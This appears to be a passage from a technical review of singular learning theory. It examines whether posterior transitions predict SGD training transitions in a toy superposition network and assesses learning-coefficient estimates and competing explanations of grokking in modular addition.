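The theory's predictions also held in two smaller versions of the network. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and no 3-gon does, so the theory predicts no switch, and the 4-gon dominated at every n. With five features, the loss is 0.06667 for the 4-gon, 0.05667 for the 4⁺-gon and 0.01583 for the 5-gon. The theory predicts a switch straight from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, because the 4⁺-gon gains too little accuracy for its added complexity, and the samples showed this switch. I find the skipping of the 4⁺-gon more persuasive than the switch itself,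 because a rule of moving to the next lower loss would have predicted a stop there.

The comparison is trustworthy only over a fairly narrow range of n. Below about 400 data points, the posterior spreads out, and many samples lie near the border between two classes or resemble no known solution. High-loss 4-gons, and perhaps solutions missing from the catalogue, also take up a noticeable share. The formula is also less reliable there. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives its error as of order log log n. At n = 400 that is about 1.8, against 6.0 for log n, which is not negligible. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the formula to program synthesis, warns that the constant and log log n terms can compete with the larger ones. The apparent agreement between theory and samples at small n is therefore weak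 evidence, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into it.

The sampler fails at large n. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the region of the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, although the 6-gon has far more posterior weight, so the share of samples in each class mostly reflects where the chains began. At n = 1,000, every chain visited the less favoured solutions as well as the 6-gon.

### How close the agreement is

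The close match between the predicted switch at a sample size of 601 and the observed switch between 600 and 700 is probably partly luck. Near the switch, changing the free energy difference between the two solutions by one unit moves the critical sample size by about 55 data points, and the calculation omits several contributions that could each be a few units.

Two of them favour the 6-gon. The loss rises only gently in the 6-gon's three additional quadratic directions, so more of the surrounding parameters fit nearly as well. The 5-gon's sixth arrow is harmless only while it is short, which restricts the 5-gon to a small part of the prior. Chance variation in the data can favour a 5-gon instead. Each feature appears about 100 times among 600 examples, give or take 9, and the 5-gon that ignores the rarest feature gains an advantage.

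These contributions also make it hard to tell from the result alone whether the factor of one half applies. With the full squared error, the prediction matches the observed switch with almost no further correction, but if the error is halved, the omitted terms would have to favour the 6-gon by about 5.4 to 6.2 units in total, which is large but possible. It is safer to conclude that the theory correctly predicted the direction and rough scale of the switch.

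Even this depended on exact LLCs. Chen and colleagues also estimated the LLCs using SGLD with hand-tuned step sizes, and got 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.59 between runs. The estimated gap is 1.3 instead of 1.5, which would put the switch at about 540 data points. But the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.0, and within one standard deviation the switch could fall anywhere from roughly 210 to 920.

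Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes an earlier master's thesis that produced posterior switches in simple ReLU networks by changing the true distribution. Chen and colleagues kept the distribution fixed and changed only the amount of data, which tests the trade-off between n and log n directly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites their work as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the connection to SGD conjectural. For example, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the posterior does.

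## Superposition, 2023: what gradient descent did

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network with SGD and recorded which polygons it passed through. Training moved from simpler solutions to more complex ones, as the posterior does when data accumulate, but through a different sequence of polygons.

### Two sets of training runs

In the first experiment, the network trained on 1,000 examples, with another 5,000 held back for testing. Each run started at a 4-gon with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) added to the parameters. Chen and colleagues chose this starting point so that runs would soon reach solutions with high loss, which makes transitions easier to observe. SGD ran for 4,500 epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, for a total of 225,000 steps.

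They used 30 random seeds, and most runs made no transition. Their appendix plots every run that did, seven in total, and the main text shows an example that may be an eighth.

The second experiment had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, again with 1,000 training examples. Each run started from a sample of the posterior at n = 100. The posterior is spread out when n is this small, so the starting points were more varied than in the first experiment.

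In both experiments the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus were at the losses of solutions in the catalogue of 18, so training spent long periods near the same polygons that the posterior concentrates around.

### Falling loss, rising complexity

A typical run went from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. Each plus marks an ignored feature with a small constant output, and each minus marks a corner whose output is always zero. The network therefore represented three features, then four, then five. The loss fell and the estimated LLC rose at each step, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

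They list four sequences of solutions across the two experiments:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/3. For the 4-gons, each represented feature lowers this by 1/18, and each plus lowers it by 1/144. The table below gives the loss and LLC on either side of each transition. The LLCs are estimates, except those of the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon, which are exact. The last column gives the number of data points at which the two free energies cross, calculated from these values and the prior's penalty by the same method as the prediction of 601 for the 5-gon and 6-gon.

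| Training transition | Loss | LLC | Free energies cross at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | n = 23 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | n = 94 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | n = 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | n = 82 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | n = 222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | n = 190 |
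| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7.0 | n = 237 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7.0 → 8.5 | n = 1,595 |

In each of the first seven transitions, the network represents one more feature and has one fewer plus, while the number of features whose output is always zero stays the same. A feature with a constant output seems to gain an arrow each time. Only the last transition activates a feature whose output was always zero. None of the individually plotted runs includes that transition, so it presumably comes from the set of 400.

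Chen and colleagues used one fixed set of sampler settings to estimate the LLC during training, because they could not know in advance which solution a run would visit. With these settings, the most degenerate solutions got negative estimates, although the order of the estimates was still right. The estimates in the table come from separate, longer sampling runs with hand-picked step sizes. Chen and colleagues discarded any of these runs in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point.

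Without that filter, a sampler that moves into a better solution keeps the estimate too low until SGD has moved there too, so some of the rise seen along a training run could come from the sampler. But the order of the solutions was much the same in the filtered estimates, so the sampler can't be the whole explanation.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

These results led Chen and colleagues to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." A dynamical transition is a training transition, and its antecedent is a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, α and β.

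They expect Bayesian and dynamical transitions to be related because critical points of the loss matter to both. The posterior concentrates around critical points, and a general principle of dynamics is that critical points shape the paths of a system moving downhill. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the transitions correspond, only that it makes it reasonable to expect many of them to.

The hypothesis is weaker than it may seem, because Chen and colleagues count a Bayesian transition whenever two solutions swap places in the posterior's ranking, even if a third solution has nearly all the posterior probability. At 1,595 data points, where the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon, the 6-gon is more than a hundred million times as probable as either, according to the formula.

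With this definition, and ignoring constants, a training transition that lowers the loss has an antecedent when n / log n = Δλ / Δloss has a solution, which it does as long as the LLC rises by enough. Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, wrote in an online discussion that at large n the only real requirement is that the new solution has a higher LLC.

Chen and colleagues then checked each transition by plotting the free energies of both solutions, including the prior's penalty and the uncertainty in the LLC estimates. They concluded that six of the eight transitions probably have antecedents. The evidence for the other two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, was inconclusive because the free energies cross at very small n, where slight changes in the LLCs or constants can move or remove the crossing.

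In 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, the estimated LLC rises by 0.07, but each of the two estimates varies by about 0.9 between sampling runs, so the rise is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Without the prior's penalty there would be no crossing, because Δλ / Δloss is about 1.4 and n / log n is never below 2.7 for n above 1.

The six favourable cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Five of them have crossings below 400 data points, where Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into comparisons of the formula with the posterior. For 4⁺ → 5, they take the LLC gap to be 2 and so calculate a crossing at 380 rather than 237, but that is still below 400. The theorem behind the formula also requires an analytic loss, and the loss isn't analytic at the 4-gons, which appear in seven of the eight transitions.

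The theory also predicts that if training passes through several solutions in the same order as the posterior would, each crossing should come at a larger n than the one before. All three sequences with more than one step satisfy this: 23 then 94; 82 then 222; and 190, then 237, then 1,595. The gap between 190 and 237 is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Still, this prediction could have failed more easily than the prediction that the LLC rises.

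### The missing switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon

At the 1,000 data points used in training, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the posterior weight of the 5-gon, and the samples also put the 6-gon well ahead. But SGD did not move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in any run. It did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, even though the 5⁺-gon has about a thirtieth of the 5-gon's posterior weight at that size.

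The 5⁺-gon also compares poorly with the 6-gon. Both have an LLC of 8.5, so the complexity terms cancel, and the 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.06180 − 0.04819 = 0.01361. The leading terms therefore give the 6-gon the lower free energy at every n. The prior reduces the 5⁺-gon's free energy by 2.75 relative to the 6-gon's, because the 5⁺-gon has smaller parameters. This outweighs the difference in loss only below 2.75 / 0.01361 ≈ 202 data points, where the 5-gon has lower free energy than either.

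These results don't refute the hypothesis, which doesn't require SGD to make every Bayesian transition, but they do mean that the posterior doesn't reliably predict where a given run will end. Chen and colleagues suggest that a transition may not appear in SGD runs because the two regions are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier, or because the transition is unlikely at each step. Only four of the individually plotted runs reached the 5-gon by a transition, so there were few chances to see a rare one.

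The geometry of the 5-gon suggests a more specific explanation. Its sixth arrow and bias, three parameters in all, can vary without changing any output, so their gradient is exactly zero on every batch. These parameters have to change to make a sixth corner, but SGD has no slope or noise to move them.

A path with no barrier leads from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. The loss stays the same as the sixth arrow shrinks to zero length and its bias rises to zero. The loss then falls as the bias rises further, until the bias reaches 1/12. A network near the edge of the flat region could cross that edge to where the loss falls. At the 5⁺-gon, every small change except a rotation of the whole figure raises the loss, so the loss must rise before the network can reach the 6-gon from there. Even Chen and colleagues' posterior sampler got stuck in the 5⁺-gon at n = 4,000.

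How long would noise take to push a network over such a barrier? Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, answer this for an idealized process in which parameters roll downhill while Gaussian noise of equal strength pushes them in all directions. For two separate solutions with equal loss and a single simple pass between them, the average waiting time at low noise is approximately

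C · ε^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) · e^(h/ε)

where h is the height of the barrier, ε the temperature (the strength of the noise), d the number of parameters, and λ and m the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the starting solution. The barrier has the largest effect, because it is in the exponent. But with the barrier fixed, a lower learning coefficient means a longer wait. If two solutions had coefficients of 7 and 8.5 and were otherwise alike, a network would stay in the first about 1,000 times as long at ε = 0.01.

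Degeneracy therefore makes a solution harder to leave, as well as raising its posterior weight. However, the superposition network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its solutions have unequal losses and the ReLU puts kinks in the loss. SGD noise also differs from the noise in the idealized process. In that process, the sixth arrow of a 5-gon would wander around the flat region until it reached an edge, but under SGD it doesn't move.

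*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a theoretical result that, for SGD on a squared-error loss, the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier and changes with the learning rate as a power law instead of exponentially. Higher learning rates and smaller batches make escape easier. A next experiment could start many runs at the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon and vary the learning rate and batch size. Lakkapragada trained 60 more superposition networks in 2025, but used them to test the timing of transitions, with inconclusive results.

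### A test that was easy to pass

The hypothesis passed its main test, since the estimated LLC rose at every observed transition. But in this model, the solution with the lower loss almost always has the higher estimated LLC. This holds for 151 of the 153 pairs among the 18 solutions in the catalogue. A process that jumped to a lower-loss solution at random would therefore pass this test nearly every time.

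The starting points also made the result more likely, because runs that begin at or near simple, high-loss solutions can become much more complex but only slightly simpler.

A stricter test is whether the solutions SGD visits dominate the posterior at some sample size n, and most don't. Of the 12 solutions in the observed sequences, eight have at least one plus, and on the published values no solution with a plus lies on the lower convex hull of loss against LLC. By the leading terms, these eight never hold the largest share of the posterior at any n. For example, SGD went from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, while the posterior skips the 4⁺-gon. The experiments give much stronger support for the claim that training and the posterior share a set of solutions than for the claim that they move through it in the same way.

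### Rising complexity without a posterior

Another body of theory predicts growing complexity directly from gradient descent. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows down near a saddle, leaves along a downhill direction, and may then approach another saddle with lower loss. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

The clearest results are for linear networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that training from very small weights first moves from the saddle at the origin to one where every weight matrix has rank 1. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it can pass on.) They conjectured, with numerical support, that training then passes through saddles of increasing rank.

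For two-layer networks, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem for the whole sequence. The target consists of independent patterns, each with a strength σ. Every pattern starts at a tiny size ρ and grows at a rate that depends on σ. The network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then learns the next pattern in a time of order one. In suitably rescaled time, a pattern appears at 1/(2σ), so one with half the strength takes twice as long. The loss has plateaus and sudden drops, much as in the superposition runs. The derivation uses neither a posterior nor the volume of a region.

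Higher rank also tends to mean a higher LLC. By the formula for Lakkapragada's low-rank networks, the first unit of rank adds 99.5 to the LLC and the second adds 98.5. A wider network paused at the same rank would have different values, but its LLC would also increase with rank. Even the prediction about order would usually hold, because each step adds nearly the same amount to the LLC but reduces the loss by less than the step before, since gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first.

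Chen and colleagues acknowledge this literature and see their work as consistent with it. They argue that studies of linear networks usually define complexity in ad hoc, data-dependent ways, and that singular learning theory could supply a general definition. This is a fair argument for the LLC as a measure, but it isn't evidence that a Bayesian transition underlies each training transition. The LLC's definition also doesn't cover saddles.

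The rival explanation also has gaps. The superposition network has a ReLU, and its runs did not start from very small weights. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that certain two-layer nonlinear networks learn stepwise, under technical assumptions about the data and about how SGD runs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extend the theory to a general class that includes convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if it needs few hidden units, such as neurons or attention heads. But according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

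The 5-gon is a local minimum with some flat directions and no downhill ones, so a gradient-based theory predicts that training will stay there unless noise or a nearby edge moves it. The free energy formula instead favours the 6-gon once there are about 600 data points, however hard it is to reach. The training runs fit the gradient-based theory better.

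## Modular addition, 2023 to 2026: from memorizing to generalizing

In the superposition runs, every training transition lowered the loss, so loss reduction alone could explain the transitions. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to modular addition, because the training loss ends up close to zero whether a network memorizes its training sums or learns a general method. Networks often memorize first and generalize much later, which is called grokking. Several groups have estimated the LLC before, during and after the shift to generalizing.

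### The task and its two solutions

The task is to compute a + b mod p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. There are p² possible pairs of numbers. When p = 53, for example, there are 2,809 pairs, and the answer for 40 and 20 is 7. Experimenters train a network on a random subset of the pairs and test it on the rest.

A memorizing network stores the training answers one by one. On other pairs it does about as well as guessing, which is right 2% of the time when p = 53. The general method uses angles. The network places the number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder. To score a candidate answer c, the network computes

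cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which equals 1 when c is correct. With one frequency, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well (0.993 for p = 53 and k = 1), so networks add up the scores from several frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method inside a small transformer and described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Because sines and cosines are the building blocks of Fourier analysis, people call it the Fourier solution.

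Nanda and colleagues also offered an informal explanation of grokking. The memorizing solution grows more complex as training examples are added, while the Fourier solution does not, so with enough data the Fourier solution is simpler. It is also harder to reach, so it appears later.

The memorizing and Fourier solutions have equal loss, so in singular learning theory the posterior favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) at every sample size, to leading order. If that is the Fourier solution, the theory predicts the final solution but does not explain why the network memorizes first.

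### Estimates from a 2023 hackathon

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated learning coefficients for this task at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. They trained five networks for each of several primes p between 23 and 53 and ran SGLD around the trained parameters. For networks that had generalized, the estimate was almost exactly proportional to p, at about 8p.

They had calculated a minimum of 4p for a network with a single Fourier circuit (the parts that handle one frequency). They suggested that the estimate was twice as high because a working network needs at least two circuits. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because they defined the coefficient as an effective number of parameters, which is 2λ, while the estimator returns λ. If they plotted its output unchanged, the estimates are actually four times the calculated minimum. This constant factor wouldn't affect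 how the estimates scale with p.

The estimates depended little on the number of circuits. At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, but their estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob explained this geometrically. If the network works as long as any one circuit is intact, the good parameters form several surfaces that cross, and the exponent at the crossing can equal that of a single surface, as it does for the loss w₁²w₂² discussed earlier.

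For comparison, they needed networks that could only memorize, so they replaced addition with a table of random answers in which a and b gave the same answer in either order. They trained networks on 80% of the table, for values of p up to 40. Up to p = 25, the estimated learning coefficient followed 0.8p² plus a constant, so it grew by about one for each training pair. Above that, the quadratic fit got worse, which they attributed to the networks being too small to memorize so many answers.

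Ignoring the constant, these two rules give about 184 for a generalizing network at p = 23 and 423 for a memorizing one. The generalizing network has the lower value, as the theory requires, and sampler settings would be a hard way to explain the difference between linear and quadratic growth. But the match with the number of training pairs is less impressive than it looks. Addition is commutative, so most pairs in the full table also appear in reverse order with the same answer. If the experimenters drew ordered pairs at random, the 500 training pairs at p = 25 contain only about 300 separate facts.

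A more serious limitation is that the memorizing and generalizing networks were trained on different data. The free energy formula compares two solutions for the same data set, such as a network that has memorized a set of true sums and one that has learned to add. A random table has no general solution, so these estimates measure the complexity of the memorizing solution but don't show what happens when both solutions are available.

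Panickssery and Vaintrob therefore also followed the estimate during training on real sums. To keep the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient at the starting point. They reported that the estimate closely tracked the loss on the held-out sums and showed when generalization began, although they computed it from the training data alone.

One commenter on their write-up could not tell from the LLC curve when generalization began. The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The LLC started to climb faster around then, but the falling training loss could also explain that. The objection seems right to me, because these networks generalized early, while they were still fitting the training data. A cleaner test needs a long interval between fitting the training data and generalizing.

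### One hundred runs with a long delay

Cullen and colleagues studied such a case in 2026. Their network has one hidden layer of K neurons, each squaring its input. It receives a and b as a list of 2p zeros and ones, in which a single 1 marks each number. It produces p outputs, one per possible answer. The training loss is the squared error.

The squared activation suits the Fourier solution. If a neuron receives cos(ωa) + cos(ωb), its square contains the product 2·cos(ωa)·cos(ωb), which equals cos(ω(a+b)) + cos(ω(a−b)). Addition requires the first term, and neurons with shifted angles can cancel the second. Squaring also makes the loss a polynomial in the parameters, so the loss is analytic, as the theory requires, whereas the loss of a ReLU network may not be.

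The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives 162,816 parameters. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the table, about 1,124 pairs, in batches of 128 with a small weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. They repeated the run with 100 random seeds and plotted the average curves.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy, measured on held-out pairs, stayed low for a long time. The estimated LLC peaked before validation accuracy jumped, then declined as validation accuracy rose. Because training accuracy hardly changed during the decline, the commenter's objection to the earlier curve is much weaker here. Similar curves appeared for other primes, widths, learning rates and weight decays.

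Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. The trace followed the LLC closely through the jump. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. They interpret this as continued simplification, in which weight decay removes some directions that matter to the loss and increases the curvature along the rest.

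The close match before that point may partly come from the sampler. As explained in the section on estimation, a direction with loss a·w² adds a·nβ/(2a·nβ + γ) to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull back to the starting point. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5. If the curvature 2a is well below γ/(nβ), or 1/6, the contribution is close to 6a, so the contributions of many such directions add up to about three times their Hessian trace. For steep directions, the contribution levels off at 1/2.

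This also explains why the trace and the estimate later separate. If a few steep directions get steeper, the trace rises but the estimate barely changes. If many shallow directions flatten at the same time, the estimate falls. The data therefore fit Cullen and colleagues' interpretation, but the estimate can fall either because fewer directions matter to the solution or because the same directions have become less steep. Only the first would lower the true LLC. This distinction matters for grokking because weight decay changes the size of the weights, and with it the curvature.

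Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only γ and the sampler's step size. They therefore kept the settings fixed and did not interpret the estimates' absolute values. Their value of nβ is about a fifth of the usual n/log n, which is 160 for 1,124 training pairs.

The average over 100 seeds shows that the pattern is common, but it obscures the timing within each run. If runs generalize at different times, a smooth decline in the average could come from sharp drops in individual runs or from gradual declines that have little to do with generalization. Aligning the runs at the moment of generalization before averaging would distinguish these cases.

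### Two formulas that give the reverse ranking

Cullen and colleagues derived the LLC for an early, memorizing solution and a late, generalizing one. They present grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one, so the memorizing solution should have the higher LLC.

The early formula assumes that the hidden weights W stay at their random starting values and only the output weights V learn. The hidden neurons then supply K fixed features, and each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of them. The squared error is quadratic in V, so the LLC is half the number of independent ways in which a change of V can alter the outputs. Each output has at most K of these, which gives

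λ (memorizing) ≤ ½·p·K

Cullen and colleagues also give a lower bound of ½·p·(2p − 1). In this experiment the upper bound is exact because the 1,024 random features are linearly independent. Each feature squares the sum of a random weight for a and a random weight for b, so it contains the product of the two weights. Combinations of such products can produce any function on the table, which has 2,809 entries, so up to 2,809 random features can be linearly independent.

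The late formula lets all weights vary. Each hidden neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by a number and dividing the outgoing ones by its square leaves the function unchanged, which removes one direction. That leaves 3p − 1 per neuron, and if no other combination of changes cancels out,

λ (late) = ½·K·(3p − 1)

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give the following values. The last two rows are upper limits for any solution with zero loss.

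| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing with frozen features, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing with frozen features, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generic late solution | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Half the number of parameters | ½·3pK | 81,408 |
| Limit for zero loss on the whole table | ½p³ | 74,438.5 |
| Limit for zero loss on 1,124 training pairs | ½·1,124·p | 29,786 |

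The late value is about three times the memorizing one, the opposite of the claimed ranking. A regular model's value is half the number of parameters, and the late value is only 512 below that, so the formula describes a solution with hardly any degeneracy.

Cullen and colleagues call the late formula a generic reference value and note that a trained network may be less complex. If some neurons are zero or duplicate others, the formula should use the number of effectively distinct neurons in place of K. Each distinct neuron adds 79 to the LLC, so the late solution falls below 27,136 if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons are distinct. They did not report this number for their trained networks, but they found that the final LLC grows in proportion to width, so the number of distinct neurons would have to be a roughly constant fraction of the width, and no more than about a third.

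The two formulas also count different things. The first leaves out the 108,544 hidden weights because it holds them fixed, which lowers the result by construction, but the sampler moves every weight at both stages of training. A network with frozen features could not fit the training data exactly, because it has only 1,024 adjustable weights per output to match 1,124 values. The real memorizing network must therefore have changed its hidden layer at least slightly.

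The late formula cannot hold for this task because it exceeds an upper limit on the LLC. The squared error over the whole table is a sum of p³ = 148,877 squares, one for each output on each input pair. Where a sum of N squares is zero, its LLC is at most N/2. That limit is 74,438.5 here, but the formula gives 80,896. The formula's derivation assumes that any change in the network's quadratic functions alters its output on at least one input. Here every input contains just two ones, so some changes alter no output.

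The same limit suggests a better argument for the ranking that Cullen and colleagues want. On 1,124 training pairs, no solution with zero loss can have an LLC above 29,786. A memorizing network with no special structure probably reaches this limit, because it has far more adjustable directions than values to match. If it does, a Fourier solution's LLC cannot be higher. This supports the direction of the ranking when both solutions are measured on the training loss, but it does not establish the size of the gap.

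Cullen and colleagues tested the late formula by checking whether final estimates grow linearly with p and with K, and they do. But ½pK and the number of parameters also grow linearly with both, so this result doesn't distinguish the late formula from either one. The result also conflicts with the hackathon results, in which wider networks had only slightly higher estimates. The two groups used different networks and sampler settings, and nobody has yet run both groups' settings on the same networks to find the cause.

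The free energy formula is doubtful at this scale. It is an approximation for large n, but a memorizing solution's LLC of 27,136 is about 24 times n, the number of training pairs. The formula may still rank the solutions correctly, but we cannot use Δλ·log n to calculate how strongly the posterior prefers one over the other.

### Why memorizing comes first

Theories of optimization directly address the order in which a network memorizes and generalizes. Early in training, a wide network often changes its weights so little that its features stay nearly fixed, and it behaves like a simpler model called a kernel method. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they call the later regime, in which the features change, the rich regime.

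Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a network in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a kernel method, can fit its modular addition data perfectly but cannot generalize unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of all possible examples, however large p is. The proof uses a symmetry of the untrained network. Nothing in the network distinguishes one number from another, so learning to add is exactly as hard as learning to add with the numbers' labels shuffled. A kernel method fixes its features before it sees the data, so the same features would have to work for every shuffled version, and no small set of features can.

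They also measured the network's kernel over time and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Far fewer examples are enough once the features can change. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that networks that fit the data with small weights generalize well from a share of the table that shrinks as p grows.

This explains the long stretch of poor test accuracy without using the LLC. Cullen and colleagues based their early and late stages on Yuandong Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), which also gives a reason for the stages' order. The hidden layer learns from an error signal passed back through the output layer, and that signal carries little useful information until the output layer has fitted the labels.

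Vaintrob gave a less formal explanation in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a 2023 conversation published by Kaarel and Dmitry. Memorizing one pair takes roughly one weight, so SGD finds each of these small solutions quickly. A Fourier circuit needs many weights to work together, and at first the gradient along it is mostly noise. Once part of the circuit has formed, strengthening it reduces the loss, and the circuit grows faster. Memorizing first is common but not inevitable. Vaintrob said that in most of the networks he had studied, generalization started well before training accuracy reached 50%.

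Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a simple model that shows how learning features at two speeds can produce the delay. Each input has one weak feature of strength ε, which determines the label exactly, and many stronger features that are pure noise. The model uses the noise features to fit most of its training labels in a time that doesn't depend on ε. The weight on the useful feature grows over a time of order 1/ε, so when ε is small, the model can reach high training accuracy long before it generalizes.

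All of these explanations depend on the path that training takes. The LLC of a finished solution contains no information about how long training takes to find that solution, so it cannot replace them. The explanations are also compatible with the LLC describing which solution remains at the end.

### What ends the memorizing phase

Many researchers think weight decay causes the later move from memorizing to generalizing. A network that starts with large weights fits its training data quickly, and weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network generalizes. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a result in which the delay is of order (1/decay)·log(initial scale), so halving the decay doubles the delay.

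Experiments on the initial weights support this account. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data, network and regularization fixed and multiplied all initial weights by a constant. On modular addition, the network learned steadily when the constant was below about 0.4 and grokked when it was higher. Mohamadi and colleagues also closed the gap between training and test accuracy by starting from smaller weights. Changing the initial weights does not change the LLC of either solution, so a theory based only on the LLC cannot explain why the delay disappears.

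A related account compares the two solutions by efficiency, meaning how strongly a network can favour the right answer for a given size of weights. A Fourier circuit uses the same weights for every pair of numbers, while a memorizing network needs additional weights for each pair. A network trained with weight decay should eventually adopt the more efficient solution.

This is related to the Bayesian account because weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior. Under that prior, the squared length of the weights enters the free energy as a term that does not grow with n. Efficiency and the LLC therefore correspond to different terms in the free energy, and in modular addition both probably favour the Fourier solution. To separate their effects, an experiment would need a general solution with larger weights but a lower LLC, or the reverse. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that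 weight size is an inadequate measure of complexity and proposes one based on how far the network can be compressed at a given level of error.

But grokking does not require weight decay. Vaintrob's networks often generalized without it, and Gning and Dohmatob's model also generalizes without it. In their model, strong weight decay even prevents generalization, because it pushes the weight on the useful feature to zero. Small initial weights, or an optimizer that tends to find nearby solutions, could play the same role as weight decay.

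How the network is trained also matters a great deal. Vaintrob and Panickssery found that networks trained with Adam generalized better than those trained with plain SGD, and that high learning rates did better than low ones even when the low-rate runs were proportionally longer. Cullen and colleagues also found less severe grokking and lower LLC peaks at higher learning rates. They measured severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run. A higher learning rate shortens every phase of training, so this average would shrink even if nothing else changed. They call their explanation of the trend interpretive rather than derived from the theory.

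*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) shows the role of the learning rate more directly. In a transformer with one attention block, trained on addition mod 117, raising the effective learning rate again could trigger grokking at any point in training. The effective learning rate accounts for the size of the weights, because a step of a given length changes a network more when its weights are small.

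*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the learning rule as a way to choose between solutions. It compares runs on addition mod 31 that share their training data and starting weights, and finds that even the way Adam applies weight decay affects the outcome. This design suits the question because a posterior defined by the data and a fixed prior does not depend on the learning rule, so any difference between the runs must come from training.

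None of this gives a general way to predict the delay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) notes that the delay can vary by orders of magnitude with the training settings, and that existing accounts mostly describe the transition without predicting when it happens. A later experiment used 500 runs to test whether free energy can predict the delay.

### Other measures and the two-basin picture

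Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, independently measured the LLC of a network trained on addition mod 53. The LLC also rose at first and then fell, but it fell smoothly, with no sharp change when the network generalized. Their own measure, an estimate of how many features the hidden layer uses, dropped sharply at that moment. The two measures still correlated strongly over the whole run (r = 0.908), so a high correlation is little evidence that two measures change at the same time.

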